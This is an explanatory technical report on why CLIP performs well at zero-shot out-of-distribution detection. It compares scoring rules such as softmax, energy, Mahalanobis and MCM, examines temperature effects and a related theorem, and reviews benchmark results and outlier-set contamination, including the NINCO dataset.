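# Does web-scale pretraining explain CLIP's zero-shot out-of-distribution detection?

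## Detecting unfamiliar images, with and without text

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an input belongs to none of the categories that a machine-learning system can assign. Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a wolf to a classifier that sorts pet photographs into breeds of cat and dog. The classifier has no label for wolves, but its probabilities over the breeds must add up to one, so it still returns a breed, perhaps husky, and perhaps with high confidence. An OOD detector runs alongside the classifier and gives each image a score. If the score falls below a threshold, the system withholds the label and flags the image, for instance for a person to check.

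If a task's classes include huskies but not wolves, a photograph of a husky is in-distribution (ID) and a photograph of a wolf is out-of-distribution, or an outlier. Since 2021 researchers have built outlier detectors on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web. In early comparisons, these detectors matched or beat ones trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, even though the CLIP detectors were given only the names of the task's classes. Researchers have proposed several competing explanations.

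### What counts as an outlier, and how to measure detection

Images can depart from a task through semantic shift or covariate shift. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), describes data as a joint distribution P(X, Y) over images X and labels Y. Semantic shift is a change in P(Y), as when new classes appear. Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while the classes stay the same, such as different lighting, another style or worse image quality. The wolf is an example of semantic shift, and a husky in a charcoal drawing is an example of covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes, illustrating semantic shift with an unknown bicycle and covariate shift with familiar categories at night.

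Most work on detection aims to flag only semantic shift. The charcoal husky is still a husky, and *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) counts such images as ID because the classifier should label them correctly. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which introduced CLIP, reported that the model is much more robust to shifted images than ImageNet classifiers of equal accuracy. This means that CLIP is better at labelling odd-looking huskies correctly, but it does not show whether CLIP can tell that a wolf is not a husky. The literature uses "OOD" for both problems.

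Two metrics measure how well a score separates ID images from outliers. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random outlier. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which set out the modern form of the problem, used this interpretation. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%. FPR95 is the share of outliers that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of ID images pass, so lower is better. A detector can have a high AUROC and still let many outliers through at that threshold. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) tested a CLIP detector with ImageNet's classes as the task and plant photographs from the iNaturalist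 collection as outliers. The detector's AUROC was 94.6%, but its FPR95 was 30.9%, meaning that nearly a third of the plants passed.

The difficulty of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection depends heavily on the outliers chosen. Near-OOD outliers closely resemble the task's classes, as wolves resemble dogs, while far-OOD outliers differ plainly in content or style. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give examples of both for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 everyday classes. House numbers from street photographs are far outliers, and several methods had already reached an AUROC close to 99% on them. Images from the related set CIFAR-10, with classes such as cat, deer and truck, are near outliers, and the best earlier result on them was about 85%. Fort and colleagues also tried the near task by hand and estimated human performance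 at roughly 96%.

Near and far OOD are harder to separate when the task covers ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) uses covariate shift to separate them, so near outliers differ from the task's images only in semantics, while far outliers also show an obvious change of domain. Its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), acknowledges that the meaning of the labels gives no clear boundary when the classes are so diverse. It classifies two datasets as near OOD, NINCO and SSB-hard, the latter with 49,000 images from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet-21K. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, who follow this benchmark, list iNaturalist as far OOD, whereas Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, list it as near. A claim that a detector is good at near OOD therefore means little unless the reader knows which dataset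 it was tested on.

### Two families of detector

The older family starts from a classifier trained on labelled images. In comparisons with CLIP, the training set is usually ImageNet-1k, which has 1.28 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. Training raises the probability of the correct label and lowers the rest. The simplest detector, Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, flags an image if the classifier's largest label probability is low. Other methods use the image's features, which are the numbers the network computes just before assigning a label, and measure how far they lie from the features of the training images. None of these methods use text. The classifier represents "husky" only as a class number, so renaming the class would not affect detection.

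CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and text into vectors in the same space. To train them, Radford and colleagues collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They searched for text containing any of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 pairs and adjusts both encoders to match each caption to its image. The adjustment raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of the true pairs and lowers it for the roughly one billion mismatched pairs in the batch. This contrastive training uses no fixed list of classes.

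The user supplies the list of classes at test time, writing each name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." The text encoder turns these sentences into vectors, and CLIP assigns the image to the class whose vector is most similar to the image's own. In effect, the text encoder produces a new classifier on demand. The wording of the template matters somewhat. In a pet classifier, for example, "boxer" means a dog breed but could be read as an athlete, and Radford and colleagues found that adding "a type of pet" to the template helped. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on all 1.28 million labelled examples.

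Like older classifiers, a CLIP classifier matches every image to one of the class names it is given, so it also needs a score to reject unfamiliar images. Ming and colleagues give the example of a tree classified as a bird. They propose maximum concept matching (MCM), which is the largest softmax probability over the image's similarities to the class names. This is close to Hendrycks and Gimpel's method, with text in place of learned class weights.

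The linear probe falls between the two families. It is a linear classifier trained on features from CLIP's frozen image encoder, using labelled images of the task's classes. The probe benefits from CLIP's pretraining but needs no text when it scores an image. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues treat it as a third type of classifier. It is useful for explaining CLIP's performance because it shares an image encoder with the zero-shot detector, so any difference between them must come from something other than the encoder.

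### What "zero-shot" means, and what it leaves open

In computer vision, "zero-shot" usually meant recognising object categories absent from the training set. Radford and colleagues deliberately used it more broadly, for performance on datasets that the model had not trained on. In work on OOD detection, the term has a narrower and more practical sense. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, explain that a zero-shot method uses no ID images, either in training or at test time, so the detector gets the names of the pet breeds but no pictures of them.

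That condition still permits extra training on other data. Miyai and colleagues classify one method as zero-shot even though it trains an additional text encoder on a separate collection of about three million captioned images. The condition also permits information about the outliers. When Fort and colleagues introduced the setting in 2021, they gave CLIP the names of the outlier classes along with those of the task, and obtained an AUROC of 94.8% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. Ming and colleagues objected that such a list is typically unavailable in practice, and MCM does not use one. Finally, the condition places no limit on what the 400 million pretraining pairs contained.

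Ming and colleagues explicitly define ID classes by the classification task of interest, and OOD relative to those classes, "not the data distribution during pre-training". Miyai and colleagues adopt the same definition in their survey because older definitions that compare a test image with the training distribution no longer fit a model trained on so much of the web. This is a sensible way to define the task, since a user who wants to sort pets wants wolves rejected, whatever the model may have learned about wolves.

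CLIP separates two kinds of novelty that used to go together, being new to the task and being new to the model. If someone trains a pet classifier from scratch on photographs of pets, wolves are missing from both the label list and the training data. When CLIP is given the same labels, wolves are still missing from the list, but its training data almost certainly included them. The query list used to build CLIP's dataset contained every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, along with the entries of WordNet, the lexical database from which ImageNet also takes its classes. "Wolf" easily qualifies. OpenAI released the model's weights and code but not the image-text pairs, so outsiders can't look up how many wolves there were.

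A high AUROC is therefore compatible with two rather different abilities. CLIP might have a general capacity to notice that an image fits none of the names on offer. Or it might reject wolves because thousands of captioned wolves have already taught it to keep them apart from dogs, in which case the same score promises little for an animal that nobody had photographed before 2021. The definition says which answers are correct and is silent on how the model reaches them. (Some researchers would change the definition itself: Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, draw the boundary separately for each model, and Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, hold that definitions by category break down for models of this kind.)

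### Four explanations and what each predicts

CLIP was trained on about 300 times as many images as an ImageNet classifier, with captions instead of labels. Its network is often larger, and zero-shot detection with CLIP uses a different scoring rule. Comparing the two detectors' performance therefore can't show which of these differences causes a gap. There are four possible explanations. More than one could be true, but each predicts something the others do not.

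The scoring rule and the choice of baseline may explain CLIP's lead, if the models it was compared with were scored using a poor rule. In that case, changing the rule while keeping the features fixed should move the results as much as changing the model does, and CLIP's lead should shrink when the other models are scored with a better rule. Some evidence supports this explanation. Ming and colleagues trained a linear probe on the features of a mid-sized CLIP model and tested it on four outlier sets. The probe averaged an AUROC of 82.0% with the largest softmax probability as its score, and 92.3% with the energy score, which pools the outputs for all classes. Zero-shot MCM, on the same image encoder, averaged 90.8%, which is better than the probe with the softmax score but worse than the probe with the energy score.

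Ming and colleagues favour language as the explanation, and it could help in two ways. Training on captions may have made the image encoder's features follow meaning more closely than training on labels or pixels alone would have. Or text may help at scoring time, because a class name is a better prototype of a class than an average of images. If the first explanation is right, an encoder trained with captions should beat one trained on the same images without them, even when both use only image features. If the second is right, the same CLIP encoder should do better with class names than without them.

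Ming and colleagues provide evidence on the second prediction. They replaced the class names with class averages of image features and scored images by their Mahalanobis distance to these averages, and the AUROC fell from 90.8% to 73.1%. This drop is not decisive, because the energy score also uses no text and reached 92.3%. For the first prediction, *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues, 2023) compared 25 pretrained networks by image features alone, scoring each test image by its similarity to the nearest training image. However, the CLIP models had learned from 400 million or two billion image-caption pairs, and the supervised networks from 1.28 million or 14 million images, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of captions from that of the amount of data.

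The third explanation is scale. If it is correct, larger models and datasets should improve detection with or without captions, and an image-only network should approach CLIP's performance as it grows. In an early test, Fort and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 after pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has labels but no captions. It reached an AUROC of 96% against CIFAR-10, up from the previous best of 85%. A ResNet-style network with the same pretraining data reached only about 82%, and a larger one of the same type reached 90%. These results suggest that more data did not help every architecture equally.

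The remaining explanation is that CLIP rejects the outliers well because its pretraining data contained them. If so, with the model and task held fixed, CLIP should detect outlier concepts that were common in pretraining better than rare ones, and removing every wolf from the training data should make wolves harder to reject. But exposure could instead make detection worse, in which case it cannot explain CLIP's lead. Li and colleagues warn that leaked information about outliers can inflate results, but they also suggest that it can lead a model to mistake an outlier for one of the task's classes. *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) reports that detection of outliers familiar from pretraining suffers badly when the network's features do not separate them cleanly from the task's classes.

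The effect of exposure to the outliers is also easy to confuse with that of exposure to the in-distribution (ID) classes. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested CLIP on texture categories, where its zero-shot classification is weak, and a small ResNet-18 trained on texture images clearly outperformed it on near outliers. CLIP did worse there because it recognized the ID classes poorly, which is a separate matter from whether its pretraining data included the outliers. The effect of scale is similarly hard to isolate, since a dataset built from 500,000 queries is both bigger and much broader than ImageNet. Separating scale from exposure to the outliers would require pretraining data that grows without including the outlier concepts.

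## How the detection scores are computed

The scoring rule is the easiest of the four explanations to test on its own, because researchers can change the rule without retraining the network. A rule reduces something the network has computed, such as class probabilities or image features, to a single number. The detector accepts the image as in-distribution (ID) if that number is at least a threshold λ. A zero-shot detector can score an image using only class names, but setting λ so that it accepts 95% of ID images requires some ID images.

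### Scores from a classifier's outputs

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, known as a logit. Softmax converts the logits f₁, …, f_K of K classes into probabilities that add up to one, and the simplest detection score is the largest of them:

maximum softmax probability = maxᵢ exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The classifier needed labelled ID images during training, but computing the score requires no stored images or class names. The score can be high even for OOD images because the exponential function turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* reports that a network trained on handwritten digits classified random noise as a digit with an average confidence of 91%. The network was usually even more confident about real digits, so the score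 still separated them from noise with an AUROC of 90%.

The energy score uses the same logits and skips the conversion to probabilities. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it, up to a sign, as

energy score = T · log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ / T)

where T is a temperature, usually 1. The formula is a smoothed version of the largest logit, with a contribution from all the others. At T = 1 a simple identity connects the two scores:

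log(maximum softmax probability) = largest logit − energy score

The softmax score therefore measures only how far the top logit falls below the pooled total. Adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but raises the energy score by 5. To illustrate the difference, Liu and colleagues gave a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 one CIFAR-10 image and one photograph of a house number. The softmax scores were 1.00 and 0.99, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

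The energy score depends on the overall level of the logits. Training raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the rest, and because the largest logit dominates the sum, Liu and colleagues argue that training raises the energy score of images like those in the training set. This argument is suggestive, but it doesn't guarantee that outliers will score lower, because the training loss doesn't change when every logit shifts by the same amount. In their main CIFAR-10 test, averaged over six outlier sets, using the energy score cut FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. AUROC rose by only one point, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and fell on two of the six sets.

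Energy does not outperform softmax on every network. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, scored 44 ImageNet classifiers on the same five outlier sets and found an average FPR95 of 52.7% for softmax and 53.0% for energy, but the two scores differed widely on individual networks. Switching from softmax to energy lowered FPR95 from 36.5% to 27.2% for one ConvNeXt V2 network pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K, but raised it from 61.4% to 90.9% for a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet-1k alone. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) attributes such reversals to the sign of the contribution from the remaining logits, which energy adds to the largest logit and softmax subtracts from it. Subtracting worked better for a ResNet-50d, adding worked better for a MobileNetV3, and the largest logit alone worked best for a Swin Transformer.

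### Scores from distances to ID images

Other scores ignore the logits and use the feature vector z that the network computes just before them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the Mahalanobis score. The detector first averages the features of the training images in each class c to get a class mean m_c. It then estimates a single covariance matrix S, shared by all classes, which describes how features scatter around their class means. A test image's score is its distance to the nearest mean, with a minus sign:

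Mahalanobis score = −min_c (z − m_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m_c)

Unlike ordinary distance, this distance uses S⁻¹ to divide the squared deviation along each principal direction by the variance in that direction, so a deviation counts most where images of the same class vary least. The score requires labeled ID images because the labels determine which images are averaged together, but it does not use class names.

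The formula assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes share the same covariance. Lee and colleagues point out that under this assumption the class probabilities take the form of a softmax classifier, and they suggest that the features of a trained softmax classifier might therefore be Gaussian. However, a softmax classifier's features need not be Gaussian. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a statistical test on learned features and rejected normality.

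The name "Mahalanobis" also covers quite different procedures. The original detector could add a small perturbation to each test image and combine scores from several layers of the network, with weights fitted on validation data. With CIFAR-10 as the task and images of house numbers as outliers, these two additions reduced the share of outliers missed at the usual threshold from about 45% to under 4%. Most later work uses the plain formula on the final features, without either addition.

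Mahalanobis++ differs from the standard Mahalanobis score only in dividing every feature vector by its length, z / ‖z‖, before computing the means, the covariance and the test distances. Müller and Hein made this change because feature lengths vary far more, both within and between classes, than the Gaussian assumption allows. In a Swin V2 network, images with short feature vectors received scores typical of ID images whether they were ID or not. This also helps to explain why Mahalanobis detectors sometimes accept plain black or single-colour images, which tend to produce small activations. Normalising the features cut that network's FPR95 on the near-OOD set NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. Across the 44 classifiers and five outlier sets, the average fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and all but three networks improved.

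Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, treat normalisation as a dial. They divide z by ‖z‖ raised to a power β, so that β = 0 gives the plain score and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. The best setting differs from one encoder to the next. (Ming and colleagues' Mahalanobis comparison on CLIP, described above, used β = 0.)

The nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues does without the Gaussian assumption. The detector normalises the features of all ID training images and stores them. For a test image, it normalises the features in the same way, sorts the stored vectors by distance, and takes the distance to the k-th nearest:

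nearest-neighbour score = −‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

This score needs ID images but not their labels, although Sun and colleagues tested it on networks trained with labels. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet-1k. A random 1% of the ImageNet images, with k reduced to 10, worked nearly as well as the full set. Leaving out normalisation had a much larger effect, worsening FPR95 by 61 points, because ID images had longer feature vectors than outliers in these networks, and two ID images could be far apart just because their vectors were long. For vectors of length one, a smaller distance means a larger cosine, so this score is closely related to the similarities that CLIP computes.

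### MCM on three class names

MCM replaces the stored images with encoded class names. Let c₁ ≥ c₂ ≥ … ≥ c_K be the image's cosine similarities to the K names, sorted from largest to smallest. Then

MCM = exp(c₁ / τ) / Σᵢ exp(cᵢ / τ)

where τ is again a temperature. Ming and colleagues use τ = 1 by default.

To illustrate the softmax step, suppose the class names are Siamese cat, husky and malamute. Image A, a Siamese cat, has cosines of 0.26, 0.17 and 0.16 with the three names. Image B, a fox, has cosines of 0.27, 0.26 and 0.25, so it matches all three about equally. These numbers are invented, but they lie within the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Ming and colleagues observed for nearly all of CLIP's similarities.

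| Score | A (ID) | B (outlier) | More familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cosine | 0.26 | 0.27 | B |
| Energy, T = 1 | 1.296 | 1.359 | B |
| MCM, τ = 1 | 0.355 | 0.337 | A |
| MCM, τ = 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.67 | A |

The largest cosine and the energy score both wrongly rank B above A. Each of B's sorted cosines is larger than the corresponding one of A's, so any score that rises with every cosine must rank B higher, including the energy score at any temperature. MCM correctly ranks A higher because its denominator lowers an image's score when the image also matches the other names.

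When the cosines are this close together and τ = 1, the exponential is nearly linear, and MCM is approximately (1 + c₁ − average cosine) / K. The best match, c₁, is 0.063 above the average for image A but only 0.010 above it for image B. The energy score at T = 1 is approximately log K plus the average cosine, so an image scores higher when it resembles everything on the list.

Trained classifiers behave differently because their logits spread over a much wider range. Ming and colleagues attribute this to the difference in training losses. A classifier's loss heavily penalises nearly uniform logits, so the top logit is much larger than the others and softmax gives most images a top probability close to 1, as with the house number above, which scored 0.99. CLIP's contrastive training leaves an outlier's similarities to the class names nearly uniform, and all similarities fall in a narrow band,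 so softmax does not saturate at τ = 1.

If this explanation is right, the better rule should depend on where the logits come from, even when the image encoder stays the same. Ming and colleagues provide evidence for this with CLIP-B/16, the mid-sized model in most of their experiments. On the linear probe described earlier, whose logits come from ordinary classifier training, energy beat softmax, with an FPR95 of 35.9% against 59.9%. On the similarities to class names, softmax had a considerably lower FPR95 than the largest cosine alone. They did not test energy on the raw similarities in that comparison, though at a low temperature it would approximate the largest cosine.

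Energy can still be useful for CLIP-like models if something makes the overall level informative. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP on ID images, fuses four kinds of similarity into each logit, and then computes the energy. It argues that an outlier may score high on one of the four similarities but rarely does so on the fused result. *ΔEnergy* (2025) uses the difference between two energies instead of a level, and proves that under its assumptions this score has a lower false positive rate than MCM.

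### What the temperature changes

In the example, lowering τ from 1 to 0.01 widens the gap between A and B from 0.02 to 0.33. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores, so a wider gap alone does not improve them, but they can change if the temperature changes that order.

Consider a third image, C, which shows a husky. Its cosines are 0.28 with "husky", 0.275 with "malamute" and 0.16 with "Siamese cat". At τ = 1, C scores 0.347 and correctly ranks above the fox, which scores 0.337. At τ = 0.01, C scores 0.62 and ranks below the fox, which scores 0.67. The score compares the best match with the average of all the names at a high temperature, but mainly with its closest rivals at a low one. A low temperature therefore penalises ID images whose class closely resembles another on the list, and ImageNet has many such classes, including dog breeds.

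Ming and colleagues report similar performance for any τ between 0.5 and 100, which makes sense because MCM ranks images by nearly the same quantity throughout that range. They also tried a score based only on the difference between the two largest cosines. With ImageNet-1k as the task, its FPR95 was 89.2%, close to the 95% that random scores would give.

Other studies use different temperatures. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) uses τ = 0.01 for MCM and the other scores it computes from CLIP's similarities. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) varies the temperature by dataset. So two papers that report results for "MCM" can rank the same images differently.

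### The theorem and the ablation

Ming and colleagues also prove a result about when softmax helps. Their assumption concerns the outliers' similarities to every class name except the best match. It requires a number δ > 0 such that, for every outlier (strictly, with probability 1),

(1 / (K − 1)) · Σ (c₂ − cᵢ) < δ, summing over i = 2, …, K

In words, the second-best match must not stand far above the average of the names below the top one. For the fox this average gap is 0.005. Let λ be the threshold for MCM and λ₀ the threshold for the largest cosine without softmax. The theorem states that if the assumption holds and τ exceeds

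T = λ(K − 1)(λ₀ + δ − c₂) / (Kλ − 1)

then the false positive rate with softmax is no higher than the rate without it.

The proof shows that every outlier that passes with softmax would also have passed without it. An outlier passes the MCM threshold when Σ exp((cᵢ − c₁)/τ) is smaller than 1/λ. Because eˣ is never less than 1 + x, this requires the gaps between c₁ and the other cosines to add up to more than (K − 1/λ)τ. Each gap is the step from c₁ down to c₂ plus the step from c₂ down to cᵢ. The assumption limits the second step to δ on average, so c₁ must be large enough to account for most of the total. If τ is greater than T, c₁ must then exceed λ₀.

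The theorem compares MCM only with the largest cosine and does not quantify how much softmax helps. The assumption also places no limit on c₁, so an outlier with cosines of 0.30, 0.16 and 0.16 satisfies it and could pass as in-distribution under both scores. T is not quite a constant, since λ changes with the temperature and c₂ varies from image to image.

Ming and colleagues checked the condition with 100 ImageNet classes as the task and iNaturalist plants as outliers. They read approximate values off their score distributions (λ₀ = 0.26, δ = 0.03, c₂ = 0.23 and λ = 0.011) and obtained T ≈ 0.65, which is below the τ = 1 that they used. However, the margin depends heavily on rounding. A threshold λ of 0.0106 also rounds to 0.011, but it would give T ≈ 1.05, and the theorem would no longer apply at τ = 1.

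Softmax lowered FPR95 by 22.6 points in the same setting, a measured effect that doesn't depend on the theorem. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the task, softmax lowered the average FPR95 over four outlier sets from 69.08% to 42.74% and raised AUROC from 83.6% to 90.8%. The encoder, class names and test images were the same in both cases, so the 26-point difference in FPR95 is due to the scoring rule alone.

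Softmax made little difference on some narrower tasks. For a set of cat and dog breeds, FPR95 was 0.14% without softmax and 1.70% with it. For 101 kinds of food, it was 2.37% without softmax and 1.86% with it. But for a mixed set of 20 ImageNet classes, from sailboats to starfish, softmax lowered FPR95 from 13.9% to 2.6%. Ming and colleagues attribute the pattern to task difficulty and note that the gap between ID images and outliers can shrink as the number of classes grows. The number of classes can't fully explain the pattern, since softmax helped far more with 20 mixed classes than with 101 foods. The variety of the classes may matter more. A photograph of a dog probably resembles every breed name to some extent, while a landscape resembles none of them, so raw similarity already separates the two images on a pet task.

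### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Changing the score can easily affect the measured result more than changing the model. Sun and colleagues applied several scores to a single ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k. Averaged over four outlier sets, the FPR95 was 54.7% for the nearest-neighbour score, 58.4% for energy, 67.0% for the maximum softmax probability and 87.4% for the unnormalised Mahalanobis score. A second model with an average FPR95 of 60% would look worse than this ResNet-50 if the ResNet-50 were evaluated with the nearest-neighbour or energy score, and better if it were evaluated with either of the other two.

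Even when two models are compared using the same score, that score may suit one encoder better than the other. *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* trained linear probes for CIFAR-10 on several frozen encoders and tested them on 30 ImageNet classes. Switching from softmax to energy raised AUROC from 95.8% to 98.9% for an encoder pretrained with labels, but lowered it from 69.4% to 62.2% for MoCo v2, which was pretrained on the same images without labels. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 scores on each of eight image encoders and found that the best score changed with the encoder, although Mahalanobis-family scores were most often the best. It is safest to report several scores for every encoder. Choosing the best score after seeing the outlier results gives an upper bound on performance, because those results would not be available before deploying a detector.

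The ID data must also match. Both detectors should be tested on the same classes and images, and distance-based scores should use the same stored images. Even then, MCM uses 1,000 class names, while a Mahalanobis detector for the same task may use 1.28 million labelled photographs. Temperature, feature normalisation and the value of k are part of the score's definition, so changing any of them changes what the experiment compares.

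Language might help by improving the image features, which we can test by comparing encoders, or by providing better class prototypes, which we can test by comparing prototypes on one encoder. Comparing encoders requires a vision-only score, because an ordinary ImageNet classifier has no text encoder and cannot run MCM. When comparing prototypes, we can keep the MCM formula, which works with averages of image features as well as with encoded names. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested the image-average version on DINOv3, an encoder pretrained on images alone, and it achieved the highest AUROC of their 21 scores on their benchmark.

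## How large CLIP's advantage over ImageNet-trained detectors is

The claim that CLIP matches or beats detectors trained on ImageNet rests largely on a 2022 comparison by Ming and colleagues. All 1,000 ImageNet classes counted as in-distribution, and the outliers were plants from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and a set of textures. The researchers ran MCM on the mid-sized CLIP-B/16 and the larger CLIP-L/14. They compared it with MOS, which sorts the classes into groups and fine-tunes a ResNet-style network called BiT, and with vision transformers (ViTs) of two sizes, fine-tuned on ImageNet as Fort and colleagues had proposed. Each cell below gives FPR95, then AUROC, in percent.

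| Outliers | MOS (BiT) | Fine-tuned ViT-B | Fine-tuned ViT-L | MCM, CLIP-B/16 | MCM, CLIP-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 9.28 / 98.15 | 15.07 / 96.64 | 15.74 / 96.51 | 30.91 / 94.61 | 28.38 / 94.95 |
| SUN | 40.63 / 92.01 | 54.12 / 86.37 | 52.34 / 87.32 | 37.59 / 92.57 | 29.00 / 94.14 |
| Places | 49.54 / 89.06 | 57.99 / 85.24 | 55.14 / 86.48 | 44.69 / 89.77 | 35.42 / 92.00 |
| Textures | 60.43 / 81.23 | 53.32 / 84.77 | 51.38 / 85.54 | 57.77 / 86.11 | 59.88 / 84.88 |
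| Average | 39.97 / 90.11 | 45.12 / 88.25 | 43.65 / 88.96 | 42.74 / 90.77 | 38.17 / 91.49 |

The better CLIP detector's average AUROC was 1.4 points higher than that of MOS and 2.5 points higher than that of the better transformer baseline. This was striking at the time for detectors that used only class names. However, the baselines date from 2022, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

Even in 2022, CLIP's lead was fragile. CLIP-B/16 beat MOS on AUROC but had a worse FPR95 (42.74% against 39.97%). On plants, MOS let through about a third as many outliers as either CLIP model. Much of CLIP's average lead over MOS comes from textures, on which MOS did badly. Without them, MOS averages 93.1% AUROC, between CLIP-B/16 (92.3%) and CLIP-L/14 (93.7%). Small changes to the CLIP setup mattered about as much as the choice between CLIP and an ImageNet-trained detector. With textures included,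 a ResNet-style CLIP model of similar size to CLIP-B/16 averaged 89.97% AUROC, just below MOS. Averaging five prompt templates instead of using only one lowered CLIP-L/14's FPR95 by about three points, which is more than its lead over MOS on that metric.

Ming and colleagues also used transformer checkpoints pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining on more than ImageNet-1k's 1.28 million images. It gives only one result per transformer, although later tests showed that these networks' performance depends strongly on the choice of score.

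### ID objects hidden in the outlier sets

Another problem is that many images in the outlier sets show ImageNet classes. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of eleven sets that researchers commonly pair with ImageNet-1k. They found ID objects in 59.5% of the images from Places, 41.6% of those from SSB-hard (one of the two near-OOD sets in OpenOOD), 25.6% of the textures and only 2.5% of the iNaturalist plants. These percentages exclude images that they could not classify with confidence.

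Some of the categories themselves overlap. Places includes hayfields and lagoons, while ImageNet-1k has classes for hay, lakeshore and seashore. In other cases the category doesn't overlap, but a particular photograph contains an ImageNet object, as when an image of the texture "striped" shows a zebra or a picture of the sky has a plane in it. Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as an outlier only if no ID class appears anywhere in it, even in the background. That rule is strict, and a user who cares only about the main subject might still call the sky picture an outlier, but it is harder to defend calling the hayfield one.

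When an image labelled OOD also contains an ID object, a detector that correctly recognises the object can be marked wrong. In one of their examples, a photograph shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, in front of oranges, which are one. A vision transformer recognises the oranges and scores the image above its threshold, which the benchmark counts as a false positive. A ResNet-50 wrongly guesses squirrel monkey with low confidence, which the benchmark counts as a correct rejection.

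A rough calculation shows how much this contamination can matter. If a detector ranked every true outlier below every ID image, but scored images with hidden ID objects just like ordinary ID images, 95% of the contaminated images in Places would pass at the usual threshold. Its FPR95 would be about 57%. Its AUROC would be about 70%, because it could do no better than chance on the 59.5% of images that are contaminated. Both CLIP models and MOS did far better than this on Places. The calculation exaggerates the effect, since an object in the background is harder to recognise than the subject of an ordinary ImageNet photograph. But a detector can only reach an AUROC of 92% on Places by giving low scores to many images that contain an ImageNet class.

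Contamination should therefore favour models that recognise fewer of the ID classes. In the 2022 comparison those were the CLIP models, which classified 67.0% and 73.3% of ImageNet images correctly, against 81.3% and 84.1% for the transformers. The results fit this account, since the transformers missed about half as many outliers as MCM on the nearly clean plant images, but MCM did better on Places. Plants and scenes differ in many other ways, however, so the pattern is only suggestive. For more direct evidence, Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from Places and rescored a vision transformer. Its false positive rate fell by 19.6 points with the softmax score and by 26.3 points with the Mahalanobis score, so contamination had made both scores look worse than they were, especially Mahalanobis, the better of the two.

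### CLIP on a cleaned test set

To replace these sets, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects". It contains 5,879 images in 64 classes, and they checked every image themselves. The classes include fur seals, donuts and cat-faced spiders, which look much like ImageNet's sea lions, bagels and barn spiders. The table gives the false positive rate at the usual threshold, averaged over the 64 classes, for a few of the models they tested.

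| Model | Training images | Softmax score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 72.4 | 62.1 |
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | ImageNet-1k | 69.5 | 57.1 |
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 51.9 | 27.5 |
| CLIP-B/16, zero-shot | web images and captions | 79.8 (MCM) | 79.1 |
| CLIP-L/14, zero-shot | web images and captions | 67.1 (MCM) | 67.1 |

They concluded that zero-shot CLIP was "not competitive" on NINCO. That is fair for CLIP-B/16, which did worse than every ImageNet classifier in the table regardless of score. But CLIP-L/14 beat the ResNet-50 when the ResNet-50 used its softmax score, and lost only when the ResNet-50 used a better one.

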